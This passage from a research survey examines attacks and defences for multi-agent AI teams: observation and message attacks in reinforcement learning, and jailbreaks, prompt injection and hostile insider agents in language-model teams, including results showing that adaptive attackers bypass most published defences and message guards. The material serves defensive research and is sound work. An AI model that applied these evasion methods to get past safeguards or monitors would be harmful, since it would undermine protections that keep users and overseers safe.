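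They also search through alternative actions to find a lower bound on the team's total reward. In a four-agent game called Switch, they guaranteed one team a reward of at least 14 for changes of up to 0.036. A PGD attack of that size reduced its reward to 14.4, so a stronger attack of the same size could lower it by at most another 0.4. A QMIX team on the same game had a guaranteed reward of −20 and scored −20 under attack, so its bound was accurate even though the team performed badly.

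### Certifying a whole episode

An agent can change a few unimportant actions and still win, so certifying every action is stricter than necessary. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead certify the total reward of a single agent. The agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, without a vote. If it wins with probability at least p when there is no attack, then

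P(win under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B limits the combined L2 size of all the changes in the episode. The attacker may choose each change after seeing everything that has happened so far, including the effects of earlier noise. An agent that normally wins 95% of the time is certain to win at least 74% if B equals σ, 36% if B is twice σ, and 9% if B is three times σ.

The budget covers the whole episode, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over 100 steps can make each change only a tenth of B. The certificates were useful for one round of the video game Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but Kumar and colleagues found that they didn't scale to a full game.

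In the single round and in a pole-balancing task, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than an undefended agent's measured reward under attack. Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agent and did much less damage than the guarantee allowed. They couldn't tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak, so the agent's robust value could lie anywhere between the guaranteed reward and the reward measured under their attack.

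The experiments used only single agents. The proof doesn't depend on how observations lead to actions, so it should also cover a team whose members all add noise, provided that B limits the combined change to their observations.

### The 2026 path-finding study

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, combined adversarial training with a penalty based on smoothing. Four agents on an 8-by-8 grid had to reach their goals without colliding. Each agent saw a 5-by-5 window in three layers, for obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal, which made 75 numbers, all 0 or 1. At each step, the attacker could shift every number in all four agents' observations by up to ε, as long as it stayed between 0 and 1.

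The first method, Adv-PPO, trains partly on attacked observations generated with a frozen copy of the undefended policy. It also penalizes the policy for changing its action probabilities when its observation changes slightly, and it keeps the version that does best under attack. The second method, Adv-PPO+MACER, trains the resulting policy further with a penalty for small certified radii.

The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The averages and worst results cover 21 attack settings, which use FGSM, PGD and three kinds of sensor noise. The last row is for a policy that learned smoothing afterwards by imitating an Adv-PPO policy.

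| Policy | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
| Smoothing learned afterwards | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

Both methods helped greatly against the attacks in the test, but the worst-case figures are less reliable. Ahmed attributes the undefended policy's 2.5% to single-step FGSM at ε = 0.20. Ten-step PGD at the same budget left that policy at 72.5%, even in the worst of five restarts. This fails a check used in classifier research, that an attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step.

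One possible reason is that both attacks are designed only to stop an agent from preferring its usual action, whether or not the new action harms the team. An attacker that first chose a harmful action, as Lin and colleagues' did in StarCraft, might do more damage. Ahmed does not claim that the reported figures are the worst case.

The certificate guarantees only that, for a single observation, a smoothed version of the policy would keep choosing the same action within the radius. It doesn't cover the policies the agents used, which had no smoothing. Adding smoothing reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed used the certificate only to check how stable the policies were. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the team will reach its goals, and the policy in the last row had the largest radius but the worst results under attack.

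The smoothing penalty may not explain the improvement over Adv-PPO either. It barely changed the average radius, and the second method also trained for longer, on more attacked observations and with more exploration. Ahmed doesn't report results for the same extra training without the penalty.

### Attacks that a certificate does not cover

A certificate gives no information about changes larger than its radius. In the path-finding task, a sensor that falsely reports one wall changes a single number from 0 to 1. This change has an L2 size of 1, about seven times the best method's average radius. Shifting all 75 numbers by 0.20 has an L2 size of 0.20 · √75, or 1.73, about twelve times that radius. If an attacker can shift every number by up to ε, its changes are certain to stay within that radius only when ε is below about 0.016.

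A certificate for observations also doesn't cover attacks through another channel. Suppose an attacker hijacks one robot and parks it in a narrow corridor. The other robots see it correctly, so limiting the size of false observations doesn't help. Their actions may be stable, but they still can't get past. The neutral bystanders in StarCraft exploited the same weakness in defences against false readings. Certified defences for messages rely on different limits, such as the number of messages the attacker can corrupt.

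### ATSA: a randomized training attacker

A less drastic way to reduce overfitting is to keep the training attacker but make it less predictable. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATSA because existing methods often overfit to the altered observations they train on.

ATSA splits the attacker into two parts, a director and a generator, that learn alongside the team. The director chooses how the agents' behaviour should change, and the generator alters their observations to produce that change. The director is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for the entropy of its choices, so it keeps using several harmful options instead of settling on one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum of this combined objective.

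The two-entrance example shows how this could help. An ordinary attacker always comes from the unguarded side, so the team keeps switching between entrances. Suppose the attacker instead picks each side with probability proportional to exp(−V/α), where V is the team's value against an attack from that side and α is the weight on entropy. With α = 2 and a team that guards left, 40% of attacks come from the left and 60% from the right. Guarding right then has a value of 0.58 and hedging 0.6, so the team learns to hedge. The attacks then split evenly, and hedging remains the best response. With α = 1, only 31% of attacks come from the left, so guarding right has a value of 0.65, which is higher than hedging, and the team keeps switching.

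Zhou and colleagues report that ATSA withstood various changes to observations in StarCraft II and simulated driving, outperformed earlier methods, and did well without an attack. These results concern attacks on observations, which ATSA also trains against. The director's randomness exposes the team to more ways of misleading an agent, but not to a teammate that the attacker fully controls.

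## Message filters and attackers that learn to evade them

An agent that relies on its teammates' messages can be misled even when its own observations are accurate. In the SMAC battle 1o_2r_vs_4r, only a scouting unit called an Overseer knows where the four enemy Reapers are, and the two Roaches that must fight them depend on its messages. Messages between agents are usually lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, which the agents learn to write and read during training. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that an altered message indistinguishable from a normal one could severely degrade a team's performance, though the harm decreased as the number of honest agents grew.

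Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied a compromised agent that acts normally and alters only what it sends. In one version of the attack, it blends its intended message m with a harmful one, δ:

sent message = (1 − ω) · m + ω · δ

A neural network computes δ from the agent's history, the messages it has received and the message it was about to send. Reinforcement learning trains the network to lower the team's reward and penalizes it for straying far from m. Because the agent otherwise behaves as usual, its teammates have little reason to suspect it.

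### Detecting and repairing a message

The defence is a filter between senders and receivers. A detector network estimates the probability that each message needs repair, and the filter flags the message with that probability. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with its estimate of the original. The team's normal communication system then combines the repaired and unflagged messages and passes them on.

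The filter trains against a fixed attacker. The detector learns partly from the team's reward and partly from labels that show which messages the attacker altered. The reconstructor learns to produce output close to the original message. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should leave as they are, so that false alarms do less harm. When Xue and colleagues replaced either network with random choices, the team recovered poorly.

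Both networks examine one message at a time, which limits the false messages they can catch. Suppose an honest message is 0 when the enemy is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, and the training attacker adds 3 to every message. The detector can learn to flag anything above 2, and the reconstructor can learn to subtract 3. But if a new attacker sends 1 instead of 0, the false message is identical to an honest one, and no amount of training would let a filter detect it from that message alone. The filter would need to compare it with something else, such as another agent's report or the sender's earlier messages.

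### Retraining the attacker

Xue and colleagues tested the filter with three communication methods. CommNet averages the incoming messages, TarMAC gives more weight to relevant ones, and NDQ trains agents to send as little information as they can.

The CommNet team consisted of three predators that chased six prey on a small grid. At least two predators had to attempt a catch together, and one version of the game penalized failed attempts. The attack lowered the team's reward by 33% in the version with this penalty and by 40% in the version without it. With the filter, the team's reward under attack was close to its reward without an attack.

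TarMAC controlled cars at road junctions. On the easier map, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On the harder map, the attack cut the rate from 94.9% to 88.8%, and the filter raised it to 93.2%, but the uncertainty in the last two figures was more than 7 points, so the recovery is less certain. The filter also brought the NDQ team's win rate back to about 60% on one SMAC map and about 55% on another.

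Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The CommNet team's reward fell by around 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a significant drop in the NDQ team's win rate after the attacker adapted.

Without the filter, the CommNet team's losses had been 40% and 33%, so the filter still prevented some of the damage if the filtered team started near its undisturbed level. This comparison is rough because Xue and colleagues stopped training the first attackers once the reward reached a preset level, and attackers trained for longer might have hurt the unfiltered team more. A better search might also have found a stronger attack on the filter.

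### One round of policy-space response oracles

Retraining the filter against each new attacker could produce the same cycle as with the two entrances. Xue and colleagues instead treat the filter and the attacker as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their method, ℜ-MACRL, uses policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing pool of policies for each side and trains new ones against mixtures of the other side's existing policies.

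Suppose the pools contain two filters and two attackers. The method plays every filter against every attacker and records the team's average reward.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Filter 2 | 4 | 8 |

It then finds the equilibrium of the table, a pair of mixtures where neither side can gain by changing only its own mixture. Here the team uses filter 1 in 40% of episodes and filter 2 in 60%. This earns an average of 0.4 · 9 + 0.6 · 4 = 6 against attacker A, and also 6 against attacker B. The attacker uses A and B equally often, so each filter averages 6.

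Next, each side trains a best response to the other's mixture. Suppose the team earns only 2 with filter 1 and 4 with filter 2 against the new attacker, C, so its mixture earns 3.2 on average. Suppose also that the new filter, filter 3, earns 7 against both A and B. The method adds each new policy to its side's pool, then plays filter 3 against attacker C to complete the larger table.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
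|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Filter 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the new equilibrium, the team always uses filter 3 and the attacker always uses C, for a reward of 5. Another round would train new policies against these two. The process stops when neither side finds a policy that improves on its pool.

The team's mixture had a value of 6 in the first table but was worth at most 3.2 once attacker C was included, so its exploitability was at least 2.8. The value of 5 could also prove too optimistic against a new attacker.

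A mixture of filters, like the coin flip between entrances, helps only if the attacker can't tell which one the team chose. In the first table, the team would get 3.6 instead of 6 against an attacker that knew which filter was in use.

### The missing exploitability measurement

Xue and colleagues compared ℜ-MACRL with a single trained filter. The table gives the team's expected reward.

| Task | Single filter | ℜ-MACRL |
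|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 40.7 | 41.8 |
| CommNet, with penalty | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| TarMAC, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| NDQ, 3bane_vs_hM | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| NDQ, 1o_2r_vs_4r | 16.3 | 17.7 |

ℜ-MACRL did better on every task, by 2.5% to 11%. Xue and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, but they give no figure for how exploitable it remains. They also don't report freezing the final mixture and training a new attacker against it, the test that had exposed the single filter's weakness.

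The attackers in this comparison were probably weak. The earlier drops of 40% and 33% took the CommNet team's reward to about 23 and 20, which implies rewards of about 38 and 30 without an attack. The single filter's scores in this comparison are slightly higher than those attack-free rewards, although a retrained attacker had cut its reward by 20% to 30%. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* also reports CommNet results with two of the three predators compromised. The single filter then scored 41.3 and 35.3, no worse than with one compromised predator, even though a second attacker should have made the task harder.

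The theory behind PSRO doesn't guarantee that ℜ-MACRL reaches an equilibrium. PSRO extends an older algorithm that reaches one in finite games if every best response is exact, but ℜ-MACRL learns its responses through reinforcement learning and estimates the entries in its payoff table from sampled games. If the attacker's training fails to find an existing weakness, the process can stop as if it had reached an equilibrium. Several of the Go attackers got stuck this way.

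### MA3C: a population of message attackers

In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the team itself against many message attackers, without a filter. Their method, MA3C, resembles ROMANCE, which used a population of attackers that target actions.

An MA3C attacker can alter every message in the team, subject to a limit ε on the size of the changes. A team of three sends six messages per step, one from each agent to each of the others. To make the attack easier to learn, MA3C splits the attacker into cooperating parts, each of which alters the messages one agent sends.

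MA3C keeps 20 attackers and compares them by how the team behaves under attack. A transformer summarizes recorded episodes, and two attackers count as similar if their summaries are close, even if they alter different messages. ROMANCE compared attackers by which units they struck and when. MA3C otherwise updates its population much as ROMANCE updated its archive, except that it keeps the more damaging of two similar attackers, while ROMANCE chose one at random.

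The team trains against all 20 attackers equally often, whereas PSRO weights attackers according to the equilibrium. With equal weights, the team can learn the wrong policy if most attackers are alike, as in the two-entrance example. MA3C's diversity rule makes this less likely by limiting the number of near-copies.

The next table shows success rates in percent under the test attackers for the three-corridor version of Hallway and the smaller Gold Panner map. In Hallway, agents must reach a goal at the same moment. In Gold Panner, three agents must gather at a piece of gold that only one of them can see at first.

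| Training | Hallway | 1o_2r_vs_4r | 1o_10b_vs_1r | Gold Panner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0 | 26 | 57 | 38 |
| Random noise | 13 | 51 | 54 | 41 |
| One attacker and its past versions | 88 | 28 | 61 | 81 |
| Population without the diversity rule | 96 | 54 | 61 | 68 |
| MA3C | 98 | 67 | 62 | 81 |

The diversity rule added 13 points on 1o_2r_vs_4r and on Gold Panner, but little on the other two tasks. On 1o_10b_vs_1r the attacks did so little damage that the result hardly tests any defence. On both Gold Panner maps, training with one attacker has exactly the same scores and spreads as MA3C, which may be a copying error.

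The test attackers that Yuan and colleagues call unseen came from another run of MA3C's own generator, so the test favours MA3C, as the EGA test favoured ROMANCE. It used four attackers from each of five stages of that run, including early ones with little training, and averaged the results over all 20. This average can hide a complete failure against one attacker, because a team that won 85% of the time against the other 19 would still score 81%.

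In Hallway, MA3C's success rate was 79% under random noise and 98% under the trained attackers. The noise result varied widely between runs, but it is another sign that the trained attackers were not the strongest possible.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the attack budget without retraining the team. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, they trained with ε = 10 and tested values from 5 to 80. Every team did worse as ε rose, but MA3C had the highest win rate throughout. For some larger increases in ε, such as from 2 to 15 on Gold Panner, they let the team continue training, and MA3C adapted well. This result is useful if designers can update a team after an attack, but it doesn't show that the team would have resisted the attack without more training.

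On the smaller Gold Panner map, training with MA3C took just over five days, compared with nine hours for the undefended team.

### How many false messages a vote can tolerate

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes a limit on how many messages an attacker corrupts, but not on how much it changes them. Its defence, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), trains each agent to act on k messages chosen at random. After deployment, the agent works out an action for every possible group of k messages. It then takes the most common action if it is choosing from a list, or the median if its action is a number, such as a speed.

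In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. A pair is clean if neither message is corrupted. The table shows how many pairs stay clean as the number of corrupted messages rises.

| Corrupted messages | Clean pairs (of 28) | Clean single messages (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |

The guarantee for the median requires more than half of the groups to be clean. With pairs, it covers two corrupted messages. Acting on single messages extends it to three, but the agent then has less information for each decision. In general, AME can tolerate C corrupted messages in a team of N agents only if

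C < (N − 1) / 2

An even split, with four messages reporting an enemy on the left and four reporting one on the right, shows why the limit exists. The agent would receive the same eight messages whether the left reports or the right reports were false, so no rule based on those messages alone can give the right answer in both cases.

A clean majority is not enough when the agent chooses from a list of actions by vote. Suppose two of the eight messages are corrupted, so 15 pairs of messages are clean and 13 are not. If eight clean pairs vote for one good action and seven for another, the attacker can win by casting all 13 corrupted votes for a bad action. The guarantee therefore also requires the winning action to have at least 14 votes, which the agent can check at each step.

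When these conditions hold, a vote always selects an action that the policy would have chosen from some clean group of messages. With a median, the action lies within the range of those choices. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car that could safely drive at 40 or 50 miles per hour, and so also at 45. But if the policy would steer left around an obstacle based on some clean groups and right based on others, the median could send the car straight into it.

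Sun and colleagues tested AME, using pairs of messages, in a food-collecting task with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. They trained adaptive attackers to minimize one chosen agent's reward. With one or two corrupted messages, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, which the guarantee doesn't cover, AME still did better than the alternatives. A team hardened against two learned attackers did no better than an undefended team, and both teams sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages.

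Yuan and colleagues found AME much less effective in their tasks, but most of their teams were too small for its guarantee. On 1o_2r_vs_4r each agent receives two messages, so C must be below 1 and AME cannot guarantee protection against even one false message. AME won 39% of the time there when the attackers altered every message and 60% when they altered only some, while MA3C won 67% and 81%.

AME also needs several agents to share overlapping information. On the smaller Gold Panner map, AME succeeded only 23% of the time without an attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some groups of messages lacked the one giving the gold's location. They did not test MA3C against unlimited changes to a few messages, the threat Sun and colleagues designed AME to resist. The smoothing certificates instead cover small changes to every input.

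### Choosing which agent to mislead

An attacker with a limited budget must also decide which messages to alter and when. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies this choice for an attacker that knows the team's networks and alters messages to one agent at a time.

Many gradient attacks, like those in the path-finding study, are designed only to change an agent's action, so Standen and colleagues tried two goals that also account for how harmful the new action is. One pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst. The other pushes it towards all the alternatives, with more weight on those it rates worse.

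The attacker then calculates the gradient of its goal with respect to each number in each message. It scores a message by adding up the absolute values of its gradients, so it prefers a message with gradients of 0.1 and −0.4, which scores 0.5, to one with gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, which scores 0.3. It targets the agent whose selected messages have the highest total score and attacks when that total passes a threshold.

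Standen and colleagues tested undefended teams in 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate. The new attacks did the most damage in half of these combinations, where they improved on the older attacks by an average of 42%.

The largest differences came from a traffic game with up to 20 cars that share their observations. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per episode. When about a quarter of steps were attacked, an older attack changed the targeted car's action every time but resulted in only 0.17 collisions per episode. One of the new attacks changed the action 99% of the time and resulted in 13.6 collisions per episode. A tester who counted only changed actions would have rated the two attacks almost equally.

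In a version of the predator game with diagonal moves, the attacker's choice of messages mattered less than its goal. At an attack rate of about 75%, attacks using the older goal reduced the team's reward from 35.6 to 27.3 with randomly chosen messages and to 26.7 with the highest-scoring ones. Attacks using the weighted goal and the highest-scoring messages reduced it to 17.1. Each predator received only two messages, so the attacker had few to choose from.

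These attacks did not reach the worst case. In the large traffic game, the attack that aimed for the worst action caused 18.0 collisions at an attack rate of about half, but 14.1 at about three quarters. An older attack caused 22.0 at the higher rate. In a navigation task, some attacks improved the team's reward. Standen and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents' value estimates were less accurate than the attacks assumed.

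Teams that used RIAL, in which each agent chooses from a few fixed messages, were much harder to mislead. No attack caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode in the large traffic game. But Standen and colleagues avoided attackers trained by reinforcement learning because of the computation they require. An attacker that learned from the team's losses, as the one that defeated the message filter did, might find misleading messages that these gradient attacks missed.

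## Teams of language-model agents trained with evolving attackers

Agents built on large language models send each other ordinary text instead of lists of numbers. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a passage of text by training on a vast amount of writing. Developers form a team by giving each of several models a role. For example, one agent might write a program, another check it and a third report the result. Researchers have begun to harden these teams by training them alongside attackers that keep changing, much as others did for teams in SMAC.

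### Why text attacks are hard to limit

A SMAC unit chooses from a short list of actions, so an attacker that controls it has few options at each step. But a language-model agent's action is a whole written response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a training attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The size of a change to a text also doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Text therefore has no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on how far an attacker can shift a pixel or an observation.

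*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) gives a hostile debater the same length limit as the honest ones, so it can't gain influence just by writing more. Another possible limit is the number of attempts, and a success rate means little without that number. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model sees a defender's earlier replies and tries again. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9–16.8% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

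Limiting the number of compromised agents works only if the team's membership is fixed. Some systems create new agents while running, so the share of hostile agents can change, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of language-model teams. Of the 44 evaluations they examined, 42 kept membership fixed.

Scoring is also less clear-cut than in SMAC, where a battle has a winner. Someone must judge whether a written answer is harmful, and researchers often leave this to another model. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations computed an attack success rate, but they counted different events as successes. Yang and colleagues warn that a 60% rate in one evaluation may not mean the same as 60% in another.

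### Training attackers and task agents together

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained teams of three agents to do their tasks while resisting jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to write harmful material it would normally refuse to write. An earlier method, *Evo-MARL* (2025), also built the defence into the task agents, but its agents all shared one model, whereas AdvEvo-MARL trains several separate models.

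The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of known jailbreaks, because an untrained attacker would give the team little to practise against. Attackers and task agents then learn together by reinforcement learning. The attackers rewrite harmful prompts, while the task agents try to solve mathematics problems without producing anything unsafe. Their rewards are

attacker's reward = c · f − α · s

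task agent's reward = α · s + β · t + c · f

Here s is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one, t is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and f is a small reward for following the required format. The constants α, β and c set the weights. The attackers' safety score depends on the team's final output, while a task agent's also depends on its own response. If a task agent's score depended only on the final output, an agent that wrote something harmful could still get the full score because its teammates had caught the mistake.

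Pan and colleagues set the safety weight α to 1 and the task weight β to 0.5 for the first half of training, then swapped them to emphasize the task. Before the format reward is added, a safe but wrong answer scores 0.5 in the first half and an unsafe but correct one scores −0.5. These scores reverse in the second half, so an agent that can't be both safe and correct then scores higher by being correct.

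The method decides which behaviour to reinforce by subtracting the average reward of an agent's group from the agent's own reward. If three task agents earn 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.83. Training then encourages the behaviour of the first two, with a weight of 0.67, and discourages that of the third, with a weight of −1.33. Pan and colleagues found that this made learning more stable.

Taken literally, however, the same formula would prevent the attackers from learning to attack. They all receive the same score for the final output, so subtracting their average score cancels it and leaves only differences in formatting. The actual training may have differed from the published formula. The attackers' prompts did drift further from the original examples over time, and Pan and colleagues link this to the team's growing robustness. But prompts can become more varied without becoming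 more effective.

### Results against three fixed attacks

Pan and colleagues tested the trained teams against three attacks not used in training. NetSafe gives one agent a malicious personality, AutoInject inserts harmful prompts into messages between agents, and UserHijack alters the user's instructions. For NetSafe, they used its own test set, and for the other two, they used 300 prompts from three public collections.

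These attacks were unseen only in a limited sense. The training attackers also started from public datasets of harmful requests, and Pan and colleagues don't say whether those datasets overlap with the test prompts. None of the test attacks adapted to the team.

The next table covers teams of 7-billion-parameter models in which every agent can message every other. The first figure is the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful final output, and the second is the percentage of agents that behaved unsafely at some point. The AutoInject and UserHijack figures are averages over three sets of tasks. Challenger agents check their own inputs, while Inspector adds a separate agent that checks messages.

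| Team | NetSafe | AutoInject | UserHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 34 / 43 | 30 / 50 | 31 / 53 |
| Challenger | 0 / 22 | 18 / 38 | 34 / 50 |
| Inspector | 3 / 18 | 5 / 32 | 14 / 39 |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 0 / 3 | 4 / 27 | 11 / 35 |

Pan and colleagues' hardened team did much better than the undefended team, but its rate of harmful final outputs was only 1 to 3 points lower than Inspector's. Its main advantage over Inspector is that it needs no extra agent, which an attacker could disable. Under UserHijack, about a third of the hardened agents still behaved unsafely at some point, which matters if agents can act before the team gives its final answer, for example by deleting a file.

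The highest attack success rate against AdvEvo-MARL was 17.7% across all team structures and both model sizes. The *AdvEvo-MARL* abstract gives 38.33% as the highest rate for the other teams, but the results table shows 42.57% for one undefended team.

After hardening, the smaller models lost at most 3% in accuracy on tests of mathematics, science and programming, while the larger ones improved on all three despite training only on mathematics. The abstract reports gains of up to 3.67%.

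Pan and colleagues also trained a team against a fixed pool of attack prompts. Compared with that, training with evolving attackers lowered the attack success rate by 12% under NetSafe but only marginally under the other two attacks. Training with evolving attackers might help more against an attacker that also evolves, but Pan and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished team. The 17.7% is therefore a lower limit on how often the strongest attacker would succeed.

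### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Fixed tests have been badly misleading for other language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task.

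| Kind of defence | Defences | Attack success after re-testing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95 |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96–98 |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100 |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90 |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71 |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100 |
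| Hidden check | MELON | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the defence |

The original reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% when they ran attacks from the same set against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The earlier results were therefore not necessarily wrong, but they came from tests against attackers that didn't adapt.

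The three defences that trained on attacks did no better than the rest. Their designers generated example attacks, some with hand-written rules and some by optimization, and expected the model to generalize from them.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models that judge whether an output is harmful can be fooled too.

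People were still better attackers than the automated methods. In a competition with more than 500 participants, the participants collectively defeated every defence tested. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A team that resists an automated attacker may still be vulnerable to a person.

### What this implies for a co-trained team

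AdvEvo-MARL was not among the 12 defences. Unlike the three trained ones, it generates new attacks during training. According to Nasr and colleagues, image-classifier research found meaningful robustness only when designers optimized new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. The failures of MetaSecAlign and the other trained defences therefore don't show that AdvEvo-MARL would fail too.

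But no automated attack on text is yet as reliable as PGD, so AdvEvo-MARL's training attackers may have been too weak. Data Sentinel, a detector, was trained through a contest between attacker and defender to catch adaptive prompt injections. It was reported to miss almost none, yet Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. That failure doesn't settle the question for AdvEvo-MARL, which trains a team rather than a detector, but it shows that training against an optimized attacker can still leave a large generalization gap.

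Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single models, and their success rates may not carry over to teams. Jia, Zhang and colleagues found in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that attacks designed for single agents were far less effective against teams, where some members never deal with the user directly. Attackers trained for teams did substantially better. A team could therefore look robust when tested with single-agent attacks only because those attacks don't suit it.

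### Co-training and team defences in 2026

Several later projects train an attacker and a defender together, though mostly to protect one model or agent. One difficulty is keeping the two balanced. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) updates the attacker twice for each defender update. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *AgentSafeEvo* to an agent that uses outside tools, with an attacker that generates tasks to expose unsafe tool use.

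*CoDeL* (2026) comes closer to running the test missing from AdvEvo-MARL. It tested a co-trained defence against prompt injection, without further training, on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the best rival defence on the first set, those attacks succeeded 18.9% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against a defence of that name in tests built on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. The models and settings may differ, but the gap suggests that a stronger attack might also succeed much more often against CoDeL.

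*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that watch the messages between agents across a whole team and try to identify attacks. The team ran for 100 rounds in three phases. The attacks stayed the same in the first phase, a new variant appeared every five rounds in the second, and entirely new types appeared in the third. The table shows attack success rates in percent for prompt injections on one set of questions.

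| Guard | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| INFA-GUARD, fixed after phase 1 | 23.3 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| INFA-GUARD, still learning | 22.5 | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.5 |

The fixed guard's failure rate nearly tripled, but the attacks also became more effective against the unguarded team. Relative to that team, the guard reduced successful attacks by 44% in the first phase and 15% in the third. This decline is uncertain, because the guard's first-phase figures match those that Zhang and colleagues took from its designers' paper, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

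The last two guards kept learning as new attacks appeared, so their results measure adaptation rather than how well a finished defence generalizes. OpenEvoShield also trains with correct labels for which rounds contain attacks, and a deployed team may not have those labels. The attacks followed a schedule rather than responding to the guards, and Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

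Other researchers have trained attackers to act as members of a team. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) describes a hostile agent that learns by reinforcement learning to stop the loyal agents from agreeing. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies several hostile agents that coordinate to spread false information and change their approach as the discussion continues.

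AdvEvo-MARL rewards its training attackers only when the team's output is unsafe, so they gain nothing by causing a harmless wrong answer or a deadlock, whereas an attacker in SMAC usually gains from anything that lowers the team's reward. An AdvEvo-MARL team could therefore learn to refuse every harmful request and still trust a teammate that gives it false figures. Training new attackers to cause wrong answers or deadlocks in a finished AdvEvo-MARL team would test it on a threat it has not practised against.

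## How to test a hardened team against new attackers

Most of the defences described so far have not been fully tested. Yuan and colleagues raised the attack budget for ROMANCE but didn't report training new attackers against it, and Xue and colleagues retrained an attacker against their single message filter but not against their final mixture. The procedure below fills such gaps. It adapts rules researchers wrote after adaptive attacks broke many image-classifier defences.

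### The threat model and the frozen team

The tester first writes down the threat model, before seeing any results. Otherwise, the designers can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to stop. For a team, the threat model includes whether the attacker aims to defeat the team or only delay it, and which agents it can reach.

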